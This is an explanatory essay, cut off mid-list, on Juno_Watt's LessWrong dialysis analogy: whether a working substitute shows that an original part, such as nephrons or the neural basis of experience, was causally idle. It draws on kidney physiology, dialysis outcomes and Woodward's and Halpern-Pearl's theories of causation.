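# Does a working replacement show that the original part did nothing? Dialysis machines, kidneys and the neural basis of consciousness

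## The dialysis argument and the ideas it relies on

The dialysis argument is an objection in the philosophy of mind to the inference that a part contributes nothing to a process if a substitute can keep the process going. For example, a dialysis machine cleans blood without nephrons, the microscopic filtering units in a kidney, but nephrons still do the cleaning in a kidney. The argument is aimed at a claim about neurons and consciousness, but the same inference can be made about any working system in which a part is replaced, so the philosophy of causation and the philosophy of biology are also relevant.

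The comparison comes from Juno_Watt, a pseudonymous user of the discussion site LessWrong, which collects the user's comments on the page *All of Juno_Watt's Comments + Replies*. It is a single sentence that Juno_Watt used twice in the same thread. Understanding its purpose requires knowing the claim Juno_Watt was answering and some older ideas about what it means for a part to have a function.

### The exchange on LessWrong

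In late summer 2013, Chris Hallquist asked LessWrong readers how sure they were that whole brain emulations would be conscious. A whole brain emulation is a computer system that reproduces the working of a particular brain at a chosen level of detail. From coarsest to finest, its builders could describe the brain as a whole person with certain responses, as a network of neurons, as a set of synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), or as molecules. According to the reference article *Whole Brain Emulation*, nobody yet knows how much detail an accurate simulation of a mind requires, and the difficulty of the project depends on the answer.

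Being conscious here means having experience: there is something it is like for a person to see, feel or think. Philosophers call the qualities of experience "qualia", and Juno_Watt was content to define them by example, citing the way anchovies taste and the way tomatoes look. Hallquist contrasted two views. On the biological view, consciousness is essentially biological, and no computer emulation could have it. On the functionalist view, the right causal organisation is enough for experience, whatever substrate (physical material and processes) carries out that organisation. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2023) presents functionalism as the familiar view and gives its usual label, "substrate-neutral": the organisation matters, and the hardware matters only in practical terms. A functionalist therefore expects a good enough emulation to be conscious.

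Hallquist leaned that way himself. He thought "biological" was too fuzzy and high-level a category to be fundamentally important, though he added that consciousness confused him and that he would caution anyone against being very sure. Juno_Watt, a commenter, thought the biological view deserved more consideration. It could be read as more specific than functionalism, with "biological" as a placeholder for particular physics and chemistry that nobody has yet identified. Juno_Watt also argued that lack of proof was no reason to rule the view out, since functionalism lacks proof too. The commenter added that engineers can build memory chips and write storage routines, but cannot even begin to write a routine that sees red.

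Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the site and works on the risks of artificial intelligence, was far more confident than Hallquist. If the emulated synapses behaved like the biological ones as far as anyone could measure, and the emulated person reported no difference from the inside, he would not bother to consider the possibility that experience had gone missing. He allowed that a program built only to match a person's outward behaviour might have different causes for its talk about consciousness. But he wrote that the idea of a faithful copy of the synapses producing the same talk from a different cause by accident "defies all imagination".

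Yudkowsky wanted a form of functional equivalence, which means having the same inputs and outputs, and the same internal causal relations if those are specified, at a stated level of detail. He chose the level of synapses. Juno_Watt objected that a silicon copy could still differ from a brain in major ways below that level. If those differences changed the copy's experience, the copy would not report the change. Synaptic firings are the immediate cause of reports, and the copy's firings are the same as the brain's by stipulation, so it would call tomatoes red however they looked to it.

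Yudkowsky answered with links to his essays on zombies. A zombie is an imaginary being that matches a person atom for atom and behaves identically, but has no experience. Anyone who thinks zombies are possible finds it hard to avoid concluding that experience is epiphenomenal, meaning that physical events cause it but it causes nothing. The same physical causes operate in the zombie and the person, and in the zombie they are enough to produce long conversations about experience, so experience seems to play no part in causing what the person says. Yudkowsky thinks this consequence discredits the idea of zombies. Juno_Watt did not dispute the argument against zombies but denied that it extends to silicon emulations. A silicon emulation, unlike a zombie, differs physically from a person in many ways that could explain a difference in experience.

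A commenter called nshepperd, who was defending Yudkowsky's side, then made the claim that the dialysis comparison attacks. nshepperd started from the premise that people talk about consciousness because they are conscious. If an emulation copies the synapses faithfully and nobody has programmed it to fake such talk, it must be talking about consciousness for the same reason, or else something extremely unlikely has happened. nshepperd then went further, saying that to suppose the implementation of the synapses could matter for consciousness, while the brain's large-scale behaviour stays identical, is equivalent to supposing that consciousness plays no role in talk about consciousness. The example was David Chalmers, the philosopher who named the "hard problem" of why brain processes come with experience at all. If every synapse in his brain contained a "consciousness" bit, a switch with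 two positions, Chalmers would write just as many papers on the hard problem after all the bits were flipped.

Juno_Watt replied that the two suppositions are not equivalent. Dialysis machines do not need nephrons, but this does not imply that nephrons are "causally idle" in kidneys.

### The inference in steps

A few terms help to spell out what the claim and the reply leave unsaid. A component is a part of a system that somebody can remove or replace, such as a nephron or a neuron. Removal means taking a component out without replacing it, while substitution means putting something else in its place to do its work. A component is causally idle with respect to an effect if it contributes nothing to that effect in the system as it actually runs. It is causally relevant if it does contribute, whether or not something else could have made the same contribution. The last two terms can also apply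 to states and properties, as nshepperd's argument requires, since it concerns whether experience is causally idle or relevant.

The reasoning then goes as follows.

1. The synapses of an emulation have a different substrate from those of the original brain, but each responds to its inputs as the original synapse would.
2. The emulation therefore behaves as the original person would, and says the same things about experience.
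3. Suppose that the change of substrate removes the experience, or alters it.
4. Then the same talk about experience goes on without the original experience.
5. If an effect goes on unchanged when something else has taken a thing's place, then that thing was causally idle with respect to the effect while it was there. **(The dialysis reply denies this step.)**
6. So experience was causally idle in the original person's talk about experience.
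7. But people do talk about experience because they have it. The supposition in step 3 is therefore false, and no change of substrate that preserves the working of the synapses can remove or alter experience.

The two commenters agree about how the emulation would behave. Juno_Watt accepted that a functional duplicate will talk the same way as the person it duplicates, and step 4 only combines that with the supposition. nshepperd never stated the general principle in step 5, but the argument needs something like it, because everything up to step 4 describes the emulation, while step 6 is about the person whose brain was copied.

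The same argument can be made about kidneys, with clean blood in place of talk about experience, nephrons in place of experience, and the dialysis machine in place of the emulation. A dialysis patient's blood stays clean without the help of nephrons. By step 5, the nephrons were therefore causally idle even when the patient's kidneys were healthy, which is false.

The sentence about kidneys came up again further down the thread, in answer to a commenter called FeepingCreature. If qualia could disappear while all the internal processes that add up to talk of qualia stayed in place, FeepingCreature argued, then qualia would be causally impotent. The two were discussing Charles, a character in a dialogue by Yudkowsky. The other speaker, Albert, asks him to suppose that tiny robots have replaced all the neurons in his head. Juno_Watt was willing to say that qualia do not cause what Charles says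 about qualia after the operation. That tells us nothing about whether they cause what an ordinary person says. (FeepingCreature's rejoinder was that engineers build dialysis machines specifically to replace what kidneys do.)

In this second statement of the argument, Juno_Watt accepts the charge of epiphenomenalism where the duplicate matches the original atom by atom, and rejects it only for emulations and for brains in which artificial parts have replaced neurons. Juno_Watt also adds a reason, which is that the identity theory might be true. According to the identity theory, an experience is a particular physical state or property, much as lightning is an electrical discharge, and it has whatever causal powers that state or property has. Suppose that pain is a certain kind of activity in certain neurons. Then pain causes whatever that activity causes, including a cry or a remark about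 pain. A system on another substrate might lack that activity, and with it the pain, but have some other activity that leads to the same cry. The argument doesn't require a soul or a second kind of substance, and Juno_Watt denied wanting to sell dualism in a separate discussion of qualia on the site.

### Functions and the things that serve them

The sentence about kidneys relies on a distinction between what a part does in its own system and what else could do the same thing. Philosophers of science examined this distinction closely when they asked what kind of explanation a biologist gives by saying that the heart beats in order to circulate the blood.

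Carl Hempel (1959), in *The Logic of Functional Analysis*, rebuilt such explanations as arguments, to see whether their conclusions follow. His leading biological example was the heartbeat. For the kidney, his pattern gives this:

- At a certain time, a person's body is working adequately.
- The body works adequately only if its blood is clean.
- If the body had working nephrons, then its blood would be clean.
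- Therefore, at that time, the body has working nephrons.

The conclusion does not follow, because the third premise makes nephrons sufficient for clean blood, while the argument needs them to be necessary. A patient who is getting by on dialysis satisfies all the premises but has few or no working nephrons. Adding the premise that the blood is clean only if there are working nephrons would repair the argument, but Hempel doubted that premises of this sort are generally true, because different items may meet the same need. He took over the notion of "functional equivalents" from the sociologist Robert Merton, who had social customs in mind. The premises do support the weaker conclusion that at least one of the items sufficient to keep the blood clean in the circumstances is present. An item's function therefore does not explain why that item is present rather than one of its equivalents.

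(Merton's functional equivalents are things that meet the same need. Two of them can be as unlike inside as a kidney and a machine, so the term asks for much less than the functional equivalence that Yudkowsky wanted at the level of synapses.)

In *Functional Analysis*, Robert Cummins (1975) took a statement about the heart's function to help explain something that the whole animal, or one of its larger systems, can do. He thought Hempel and others were wrong to treat such statements as attempts to explain why animals have hearts. Suppose an analysis explains how a system *s* comes to have some capacity. On Cummins's definition, a component *x* has the function of doing *F* in *s*, relative to that analysis, if *x* can do *F* in *s* and the analysis succeeds in explaining the capacity partly by appeal to this ability. For example, an assembly line can turn out a finished product that no worker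 on it could make alone. One explains how by dividing the production into simpler tasks, assigning each to a station, and describing the order in which the stations work. Each station's function is what it contributes to the line's capacity.

On this account, a component's function is its contribution to something the whole system can do, so not every effect of a component is one of its functions. A beating heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. The analysis of circulation includes the pumping but not the noise, which is causally idle in circulation. If the heart could be silenced without changing its pumping, blood would circulate as before. If step 5 of the argument about emulations held without exception, nephrons would be as causally idle in cleaning blood as the noise is in circulation.

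Cummins's definition ties each function to a particular system. We explain how a kidney cleans blood by describing what its nephrons do and how they work together. A dialysis machine also cleans blood, but we explain how by describing other components with other abilities. That explanation may be complete without mentioning nephrons, but an explanation of the kidney still has to include them.

Hempel's point and the dialysis point both start from the fact that more than one kind of item can meet a given need. Hempel used it against people who infer that an item is present because its function is being performed. Nephrons would keep the blood clean, but clean blood does not show that nephrons are present, since a machine may be doing the cleaning. Juno_Watt used the same fact against people who infer that an item does not perform a function because something else could. A machine would keep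 the blood clean, but it does not follow that nephrons, where they are present, fail to clean it.

### Experience as a role or as what fills it

A functionalist thinks of pain roughly as one might think of a blood-cleaner. Anything that does the right job in the right way counts as one, so nephrons and machines can both qualify. An identity theorist thinks of pain as more like a nephron, a particular physical thing that does a certain job in human beings. Something else would not be pain just because it could do the same job. Experience takes the place of the nephron in the dialysis comparison, so the comparison is easiest to follow with the identity theory in mind.

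People who hold these views will object to different steps of the seven. A functionalist rejects the supposition in step 3, at least if the synapse is the right level of detail, because the emulation keeps the organisation and the organisation is enough for experience. nshepperd could not assume that organisation is enough, because the argument is useful only against people who doubt it. It is meant to show them that their doubt has unwelcome consequences.

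An epiphenomenalist accepts step 6, because on this view experience has no effects in a brain or anywhere else. The epiphenomenalist objects only to the premise in step 7 that people talk about experience because they have it. What causes such talk is a separate dispute, in which neither nshepperd nor Juno_Watt sided with the epiphenomenalist.

Juno_Watt wanted to maintain both that experience may well be among the causes of what people say about it and that a change of substrate might remove the experience without changing what they say. Nobody who accepts step 5 can hold both claims. An identity theorist might have reason to hold both, because on that theory experience is a physical cause like any other, and physical causes sometimes have substitutes.

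## What nephrons do and what a dialysis machine does instead

Everyone in the LessWrong exchange took for granted that nephrons clean blood. Physiologists know this from measuring what each part of the kidney adds to or removes from the blood passing through it, so the evidence does not depend on what happens when a machine takes over. Similar measurements on dialysis machines show that they remove waste in a different way and do only some of the kidney's work.

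### Through a nephron

Each human kidney contains about a million nephrons. A nephron begins with the glomerulus, a tuft of capillaries inside a cup, and continues as a narrow tubule with walls one cell thick. Blood pressure forces water and small dissolved substances (solutes) out of the capillaries and into the cup, while blood cells and nearly all proteins stay behind. In a healthy adult, the glomeruli filter about 180 litres of fluid a day, or 125 mL a minute. Small molecules pass through almost equally easily, so glucose, which the body needs, is filtered along with urea, the main nitrogen-containing waste from protein.

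An adult has about three litres of plasma, the liquid part of blood, and would lose all of it within half an hour if the tubules did not take nearly everything back. In this second step, called reabsorption, cells in the tubule wall pump sodium out of the fluid and towards the blood. Water follows the sodium, and other transport proteins recover glucose and amino acids. About half of the filtered urea also returns to the blood.

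Cells in the first stretch of the tubule also move solutes the other way, from the blood into the tubule, in a process called secretion. After leaving the glomerulus, blood flows through a second set of capillaries wrapped around the tubule, where the cells take up certain wastes and release them into the fluid inside. Secretion allows a kidney to clean plasma that the glomeruli never filtered.

Mair, Sirich and Meyer (2018), in *Uremic Toxin Clearance and Cardiovascular Toxicities*, describe how the kidney secretes one large family of wastes, the organic anions (negatively charged organic molecules). A tubule cell first uses energy to pump sodium out. The resulting sodium gradient brings another kind of anion into the cell, and transporters then exchange that anion for a molecule of waste from the blood. This exchange can bring in waste even when the waste is already more concentrated in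 the cell than in the plasma. Other, less well understood transporters then move the waste into the tubule.

The last step concentrates the urine. One part of the tubule dips deep into the kidney and pumps salt into the surrounding tissue, which can become about four times as concentrated as plasma. The fluid later passes back through this salty region in collecting ducts. When the body is short of water, a hormone makes the duct walls permeable to water, which moves out into the saltier tissue. Of the 180 litres filtered in a day, one or two leave the body as urine.

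### Through a dialyser

In haemodialysis, the more common form of dialysis, a machine pumps blood out of a vessel, usually in the arm, and through a dialyser. The dialyser is a plastic cylinder packed with thousands of hollow fibres whose walls are porous membranes. Blood flows through the fibres while dialysate, a salt solution, flows around them in the opposite direction.

Fresh dialysate contains no urea, so urea diffuses into it from the blood. The dialysate already contains sodium and glucose at concentrations similar to those in the blood, so the blood loses little or none of either. The machine keeps the blood at a higher pressure than the dialysate, which pushes water the patient has drunk since the last session across the membrane. The blood then returns to the patient.

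Blood spends less than 30 seconds in a modern dialyser, according to Lee, Sirich and Meyer (2022), in *Improving Solute Clearances by Hemodialysis*. Urea is unusually well suited to such a quick pass because it is a very small molecule that diffuses fast, and because red blood cells have a transporter that lets their urea out. Larger molecules diffuse more slowly. Lee and colleagues calculated that a dialyser which removes urea from 252 mL of blood a minute would remove a solute with four times the mass from 188 mL, and one with sixteen times the mass from 125 mL. A glomerulus passes all three at practically the same rate, because blood pressure pushes water through it and the solutes travel with the water.

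The machine has only a rough counterpart to the first step in the nephron, and none to reabsorption. Reabsorption is largely unnecessary in dialysis because the composition of the dialysate keeps the blood from losing the salt and sugar that a tubule would have to recover. The machine also doesn't concentrate its waste. Lee and colleagues give average flow rates and session lengths from the Hemodialysis (HEMO) Study, a large American trial, which imply about 120 litres of used dialysate per session at the standard dose. Secretion is the most serious gap, because nothing in the dialyser selects particular wastes for removal from the blood.

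### The dose

Doctors measure the work of both kidneys and machines as clearance. *Nomenclature for renal replacement therapy in acute kidney injury* defines this as the volume of blood cleared of a solute in a given time. A clearance of 250 mL a minute means that urea leaves the blood as fast as if 250 mL came out each minute with no urea in it at all. The usual measure of a dialysis session is

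Kt/V = (clearance × time) / volume of body water

with urea as the solute. Urea spreads through all the water in the body, so V is the volume that the treatment has to clean. Take a clearance of 250 mL a minute, a session of 240 minutes and a patient with 40 litres of body water. The machine clears 250 × 240 = 60,000 mL, or 60 litres, and 60/40 gives a Kt/V of 1.5. *Multidisciplinary guidelines on renal replacement therapy in intensive care medicine* gives 1.2 as the minimum acceptable value for patients on long-term dialysis. In the studies that *Incremental Hemodialysis Practices and Impact on Survival* compares, patients on the usual three sessions a week had median values between 1.3 and 1.9 a session.

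While the machine is running, it clears urea 4.2 times as fast as healthy kidneys, according to Mair and colleagues. That implies about 60 mL a minute for the kidneys if the machine clears 250. But kidneys work continuously, and the patient in the example is on the machine for only 12 of the week's 168 hours. The three weekly sessions clear 180 litres, roughly the volume that healthy glomeruli filter in a day. Averaged over the week, that is about 18 mL a minute, or 30 per cent of the urea clearance of healthy kidneys.

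Even 18 is too generous. Clearance measures a volume of blood, and the amount of urea in that volume falls as the session goes on. If we treat the body's water as one well-stirred tank and ignore the little urea that the patient makes during the session, the concentration after time *t* is

C(t) = C(0) × e^(−Kt/V)

At a Kt/V of 1.5, a session removes 78 per cent of the urea. The machine has cleared 60 litres, one and a half times the volume of water in the body, but has removed only as much urea as 31 litres held at the start. Three sessions remove as much urea as 93 litres would hold at the starting concentration. A device working day and night could hold urea steady at that concentration with a clearance of only about 9 mL a minute, less than a sixth of the healthy figure.

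Specialists allow for this with the standard weekly Kt/V, which expresses a week of sessions as an equivalent continuous clearance. For the patient in the example it is about 93/40, or 2.3. Data in *A simple method for the calculation of dialysis Kt factor* fit this estimate quite well. Four patients on one form of haemodialysis had an average Kt/V of about 1.5 a session and a standard weekly value of 2.46. Adding up three sessions would give more than 4.5. *Incremental dialysis* suggests 2.1 a week as adequate, which for someone with 40 litres of body water means a continuous clearance of about 8 mL a minute.

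The exponential also explains why a bigger dose achieves so little. Doubling Kt/V from 1.5 to 3 would raise the share of urea removed from 78 to 95 per cent, because the first half of the dose removes most of it. The HEMO trial randomly assigned patients to a Kt/V of about 1.3 or 1.7. Mair and colleagues report that the higher dose made no difference to deaths from heart disease or from all causes. If these patients were ill because too little urea was being removed, one would expect the higher dose to have had at least some benefit.

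### Wastes that stay behind

Dialysis machines remove the waste indoxyl sulfate poorly. Bacteria in the colon turn an amino acid from food into indole, and the liver converts the indole into indoxyl sulfate. According to *Indoxyl Sulfate*, at least 90 per cent of it travels in the blood attached to proteins, mainly albumin, which is too large to cross the membrane of an ordinary dialyser, so only the unbound molecules can diffuse out. Lee and colleagues calculate that a solute that is 90 per cent bound has less than a fifth of the clearance of an unbound solute of the same size. *Contribution of residual function to removal of protein-bound solutes in hemodialysis* (Marquez, Tambra and colleagues, 2011) found that in patients, dialysers cleared indoxyl sulfate at 10 per cent of the rate for urea, and p-cresol sulfate, another bound waste from the colon, at 8 per cent.

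Binding is much less of an obstacle to a healthy tubule. As the tubule cells take up free indoxyl sulfate, albumin releases more of it, and the cells take that up too while the blood is still passing. Mair and colleagues report that the kidney's clearance of free indoxyl sulfate is higher than the flow of plasma through the kidney. This is possible because they calculate the clearance from the free concentration alone, while each millilitre of plasma also brings a much larger bound supply.

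Sirich, Aronov and colleagues (2013), in *Numerous protein-bound solutes are cleared by the kidney with high efficiency*, looked for more substances of this kind with mass spectrometry, which can detect many molecules that researchers had not chosen in advance. In five healthy people they detected 1,808 chemical signals, and the kidneys cleared 1,082 of them faster than creatinine, a muscle waste product that doctors use to estimate filtration. For 90 of them, clearance exceeded the flow of plasma through the kidneys. Secretion is clearly a large part of what nephrons do, although a signal is not always a separate substance and nobody had identified most of these.

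Mair and colleagues compile measurements for several wastes. The levels in the table are from just before a session, when they are highest. For the three solutes marked "free", the figures include only molecules not attached to protein.

| Solute | Level in haemodialysis patients, compared with healthy people | Dialyser's clearance, compared with healthy kidneys |
|---|---|---|
| Urea | 3 to 5 times | 4.2 times |
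| Trimethylamine N-oxide | 12 to 39 times | 0.75 times |
| p-Cresol sulfate (free) | 41 times | 0.39 times |
| Phenylacetylglutamine (free) | 122 times | 0.37 times |
| Indoxyl sulfate (free) | 116 times | 0.21 times |

Most phenylacetylglutamine is not attached to protein, and a dialysis session removes about 80 per cent of what is in the plasma. Its level is still more than a hundred times normal. Healthy tubules secrete it continuously and keep it extremely low, which a machine cannot match by removing most of it three times a week. Longer or more frequent sessions have helped less than one might hope. Mair and colleagues report that in a trial comparing six sessions a week with three, the extra sessions lowered phenylacetylglutamine by 29 per cent and indoxyl sulfate by 10 per cent, but did not lower p-cresol sulfate.

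These wastes accumulate, but it is less certain how much harm they do. In mice, raising indoxyl sulfate to the level found in dialysis patients made blood clot more readily after a vessel was injured. Some studies that followed patients found more heart disease in those with more indoxyl sulfate, but others, including HEMO, did not. Mair and colleagues know of no controlled trial in which changing the level of a particular waste improved the health of patients' hearts or blood vessels.

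Some patients on dialysis still have a little kidney function. *Residual Kidney Function in Hemodialysis* describes a study of two groups with the same total urea clearance. One group had some kidney function and two dialysis sessions a week, while the other had no kidney function and three sessions. The patients with some kidney function had lower levels of protein-bound wastes, so two patients with the same urea clearance can have different levels of other wastes in their blood.

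### Hormones

A kidney also makes hormones. *Achievements and challenges in bioartificial kidney development* lists several, including erythropoietin and calcitriol, the most active form of vitamin D. Cells in the tubules make calcitriol from a less active form that arrives in the blood, and the gut needs calcitriol to absorb calcium properly. A dialyser can correct a patient's blood calcium for a few hours with calcium from the dialysate, but it cannot make calcitriol, so doctors prescribe calcitriol or a similar drug.

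Erythropoietin stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells. The cells that produce it lie in the tissue between the tubules and are not part of any nephron, so a machine that reproduced every step in the nephron would still leave its user short of the hormone. More than 90 per cent of people on dialysis have anaemia, according to *Current Status of Renal Anemia Pharmacotherapy*, chiefly because they make too little erythropoietin and respond poorly to it. Haemodialysis can worsen the anaemia by losing some blood and damaging red cells.

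For decades, doctors treated anaemia in dialysis patients mainly with blood transfusions. Once biotechnologists could manufacture human erythropoietin from its gene, Joseph Eschbach, a kidney specialist in Seattle, and the haematologist John Adamson saw dialysis patients as ideal for testing it because their bodies lacked the hormone. *Erythropoietin* reports that plasma rich in the hormone had already cured anaemia in sheep with kidney failure in a 1984 experiment.

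In 1986, Eschbach and colleagues gave the hormone to 25 anaemic haemodialysis patients, in a trial they published in 1987. They injected it into a vein after each of the three weekly dialysis sessions, in doses from 15 to 500 units per kilogram of body weight. Eighteen patients received doses large enough to work. Twelve of the 18 had depended on transfusions, and all twelve could stop having them. In 11 of the 18, red cells rose to at least 35 per cent of blood volume, close to the normal range. Larger doses had larger effects, so the recovery is unlikely to have been due to chance. Blood pressure rose in four patients.

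These patients were already on dialysis, which cleaned their blood but did not cure their anaemia. Supplying the missing hormone cured it without any change to the machine. The trial therefore distinguished two of the kidney's functions, cleaning the blood and producing this hormone.

The injections are an imperfect substitute. Healthy kidney cells make more erythropoietin when oxygen runs low and less when it recovers, whereas a patient gets the dose a doctor has chosen. *The Influence of Inflammation on Anemia in CKD Patients* summarises guidance that doctors should generally not use these drugs to keep haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red cells, above 11.5 grams per decilitre. This limit is below the normal level for most adults because treatment can bring risks such as stroke and high blood pressure.

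### A machine with tubule cells in it

Another way to fill the gaps is to put living kidney cells into the machine, which researchers first proposed in 1987. *Research Progress and Critical Challenges of Bioartificial Kidneys in Renal Replacement Therapy* recounts that in 1998 H. David Humes and colleagues built a working version by growing human tubule cells on the inner surface of the hollow fibres in a filter cartridge. An ordinary filter ahead of this cartridge does roughly the work of the glomeruli, and the cartridge stands in for the tubules.

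Tumlin, Wali and colleagues (2008), in *Efficacy and Safety of Renal Tubule Cell Therapy for Acute Renal Failure*, tested the tubule-cell device on 58 people whose kidneys had suddenly failed and who needed continuous blood filtration. They randomly assigned 40 patients to filtration plus the device, for up to 72 hours, and 18 to filtration alone. After 28 days, 33 per cent of the patients assigned to the device had died, compared with 61 per cent of those assigned to filtration alone.

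That is a large difference, but it rests on very few people. Eleven of the 18 patients in the comparison group died, and if three of them had lived, the group's death rate would have been 44 per cent. The doctors and nurses knew who was getting the device, which may have affected the other care they gave. The comparison group also had no second cartridge without cells, so we cannot tell from the trial whether any effect came from the cells or from running blood through extra equipment. If the cells did help, they could have done so by secreting wastes, making hormones or calming the immune system. Three days of treatment in intensive care is also weak evidence about years of dialysis for someone whose kidneys will not recover.

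### Survival, and how doctors found the gaps

Without dialysis or a transplant, complete kidney failure usually kills within weeks. The American Kidney Fund's *Kidney failure* (2026) counts 557,869 people on dialysis in the United States. The machine is an excellent substitute for the kidneys' most basic output, which is keeping the patient alive from week to week.

Dialysis does much less well over several years. *Mortality in Kidney Failure with Replacement Therapy* (Forcey, Davies and colleagues, 2025) covers everyone in Australia and New Zealand who started dialysis between 2015 and 2024. Half of the Australians who started between the ages of 45 and 64 survived at least 6.3 years, and half of those who started between 65 and 74 survived at least 4.6 years. The New Zealand figures are 4.9 and 3.7 years. Too few transplant recipients had died for Forcey and colleagues to calculate a median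 survival time.

In Australia in 2024, there were 8.8 deaths per 100 patient-years on dialysis and 2.8 per 100 patient-years with a transplant. The dialysis figure may well be too low. The same report lists 2,277 deaths among Australian dialysis patients that year, which at a rate of 8.8 would imply nearly 26,000 patients, far more than Australia has. Transplanted kidneys fail too, particularly in older recipients. In the United States, the *OPTN/SRTR 2023 Annual Data Report* gives five-year survival of the transplanted organ as 90.0 per cent for recipients aged 18 to 34 with a living donor, and 66.1 per cent for those aged 65 or over with a deceased donor.

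Doctors choose fitter patients for transplants, so those who remain on dialysis are sicker on average to begin with. Some of the difference in death rates may therefore come from this selection rather than from the nephrons and hormone-producing cells in a new kidney. The death rates are what we would expect if the machine's omissions matter, but we can't tell from them how much of the difference is due to those omissions.

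A dialysis machine is equivalent to a pair of kidneys for only some outputs, and doctors discovered most of the exceptions by measuring something other than those outputs. According to Lee and colleagues, the first membranes let through few molecules heavier than about 400 daltons (urea weighs 60). That was enough to bring patients out of coma and keep them alive for years. *Functional Genomic Analysis Identifies Indoxyl Sulfate* explains that this success encouraged the belief that small, soluble wastes able to pass through a membrane caused the illness, with urea and creatinine as convenient markers for the rest.

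FeepingCreature replies that engineers build dialysis machines specifically to replace what kidneys do, and that is their aim. In practice, though, Lee and colleagues write that judging the treatment by urea has directed the design of the machines. A machine designed this way will look best when it is judged by urea.

The patients then lived long enough to develop illnesses that the test did not predict. In 1985 researchers established that beta-2 microglobulin, a protein about 200 times as heavy as urea, was building up in dialysis patients and forming harmful deposits in their tissues. Manufacturers responded with more porous membranes. In the HEMO trial, these membranes raised the clearance of the protein more than fivefold but lowered its level in the blood by only 20 per cent, partly because the protein moves slowly from the tissues into the blood and partly because the body also removes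 it slowly and continuously by another route.

*Approaches to uremia* (2014) describes patients on dialysis as "alive but not well". Their remaining illness is called uraemia. Meyer and Hostetter (2007), in *Uremia*, define it as the part of the illness that remains unexplained after accounting for excess fluid, disturbed salts and the lack of known kidney hormones. They note that specialists now attribute it mostly to organic wastes, not all of them identified. Lee and colleagues compare the search for the wastes responsible to Catch-22, because researchers cannot prove that a waste is toxic until they can lower its level, but they do not develop ways to lower it without proof that it is toxic.

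## Why an unchanged output does not show that a part was idle

Dialysis machines are too imperfect to fairly test the inference from "replaceable" to "idle". Dialysis patients stay ill and accumulate wastes, so the output does change, and someone can accept the inference without concluding that nephrons are idle. A fair test needs a substitute that leaves the output exactly as it was. No such machine exists, but a small causal model can include such a substitute.

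### A model with two sources of clearance

Let N be the clearance that a person's nephrons provide and M the clearance that a machine provides, on a scale where a healthy person's total is 100. Total clearance is then

C = N + M

Doctors add clearances in the same way when a dialysis patient still has some kidney function. In a healthy person with no machine, N is 100 and M is 0.

It helps to have a truly idle part for comparison, so suppose that a surgeon once left a small metal clip on this person's kidney, where it does nothing to the blood. Suppose also that some people carry an implant that stays off while their nephrons work and makes up the shortfall as soon as they stop. Four operations then have these results:

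| Operation | Nephrons provide | Machine or implant provides | Clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the nephrons and add nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the nephrons and connect a machine | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Remove the clip and add nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Remove the nephrons from someone with the implant | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Clearance stays at 100 in three of the operations, but the clip was the only idle part. A reader could not tell from the last column alone that the nephrons had been working and the clip had not.

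Connecting a machine hides what the nephrons were doing because the operation changes two variables at once:

change in C = change in N + change in M = −100 + 100 = 0

If a surgeon removes the nephrons and adds nothing, only N changes, and the resulting fall of 100 measures what the nephrons had been contributing. The swap does not measure this, because it makes two changes, which can add up to zero even if neither is zero.

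If anything, the swap is evidence that the nephrons were working. Suppose that they had been idle and that something else in the body had been clearing the blood. Connecting a machine that provides 100 would then have raised the total to 200. So if we know that the machine provides 100 and the total has not moved, the nephrons must have been providing 100 before. (This reasoning needs an output that adds up. It fails for an all-or-nothing output, such as whether the patient is alive, because a surplus of clearance would not show.)

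### Changing one thing at a time

The philosopher James Woodward has built an account of causation around the experimenter's habit of changing one thing at a time. Roughly, X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is a change to X that is clean enough for any resulting change in Y to have come about through X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* lists four conditions for this. For nephrons and clearance, they come to the following:

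1. The intervention alone settles whether the nephrons work, overriding whatever normally settles it.
2. The intervention does not affect clearance by a route that bypasses the nephrons.
3. Nothing that causes the intervention affects clearance by such a route.
4. All other causes of clearance keep their values, except any that change because the nephrons did.

The placebo effect shows why condition 2 is needed. Patients may recover faster after taking a useless drug simply because a doctor gave them something. Giving the drug then affects recovery by a route that bypasses the drug itself, which makes the drug look effective. Replacing nephrons with a machine breaks the same condition, because the operation also affects clearance through the machine, and this makes working nephrons look idle. The replacement also breaks condition 4, since M goes from 0 to 100. Treating the removal of the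 nephrons and the connection of the machine as separate acts does not help, because a single treatment plan then causes both, which condition 3 rules out.

On this account, the size of an effect is the difference that changing the cause makes against a fixed background. Working nephrons raise clearance by 100 both without a machine (from 0 to 100) and with one running the whole time (from 100 to 200). Comparing a healthy person with a dialysis patient gives a difference of 0, but only because the background also changes, from no machine to a running one.

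The implant is a harder case for Woodward. Removing the nephrons is what switches it on, so its effect on clearance runs through the nephrons and the operation meets all four conditions. Clearance still stays at 100. If the implant provides 100 − N, then

C = N + (100 − N) = 100

whatever N may be. No intervention on the nephrons alone will ever change clearance.

Woodward deals with this by separating two kinds of cause. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else responds as it normally does. X is a direct cause of Y if an intervention on X would change Y while further interventions hold every other variable fixed. In someone with the implant, nephrons are not a total cause of clearance, because the implant exactly offsets the loss of their contribution. But if somebody holds the implant at 0, clearance equals N, so the nephrons are a direct cause.

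Whether a part is idle depends on how the system actually runs. Nephrons that filter the blood are contributing, even if a perfect automatic backup would have cleaned it without them. There is a respectable sense in which such nephrons do not cause clean blood, because the blood would have been clean anyway, but that does not make them idle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that holding a backup fixed corresponds to ordinary laboratory practice. Suppose one group of genes produces a trait, and a spare group takes over if somebody inactivates the first. A geneticist can keep the spare group switched off and vary the main one, then inactivate the main group and vary the spare. Together, the two experiments reveal both routes to the trait, whereas inactivating only the main group reveals neither.

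### Holding the backup where it was

Woodward's total and direct causes concern what would happen under various interventions, but whether somebody's nephrons are idle depends on what is cleaning that person's blood now. Philosophers call this actual causation. The obvious test for it, the lawyer's "but for" test, gives the wrong answer when there is a backup. The blood would have been clean without the nephrons, so the test implies that they weren't cleaning it, even when they were.

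The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to deal with such cases. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. On the simplified version, X having the value x is an actual cause of an outcome if three things are true:

1. X does have the value x, and the outcome does occur.
2. If X had some other value while a chosen set of other variables kept their actual values, the outcome would not occur. (The set may be empty.)
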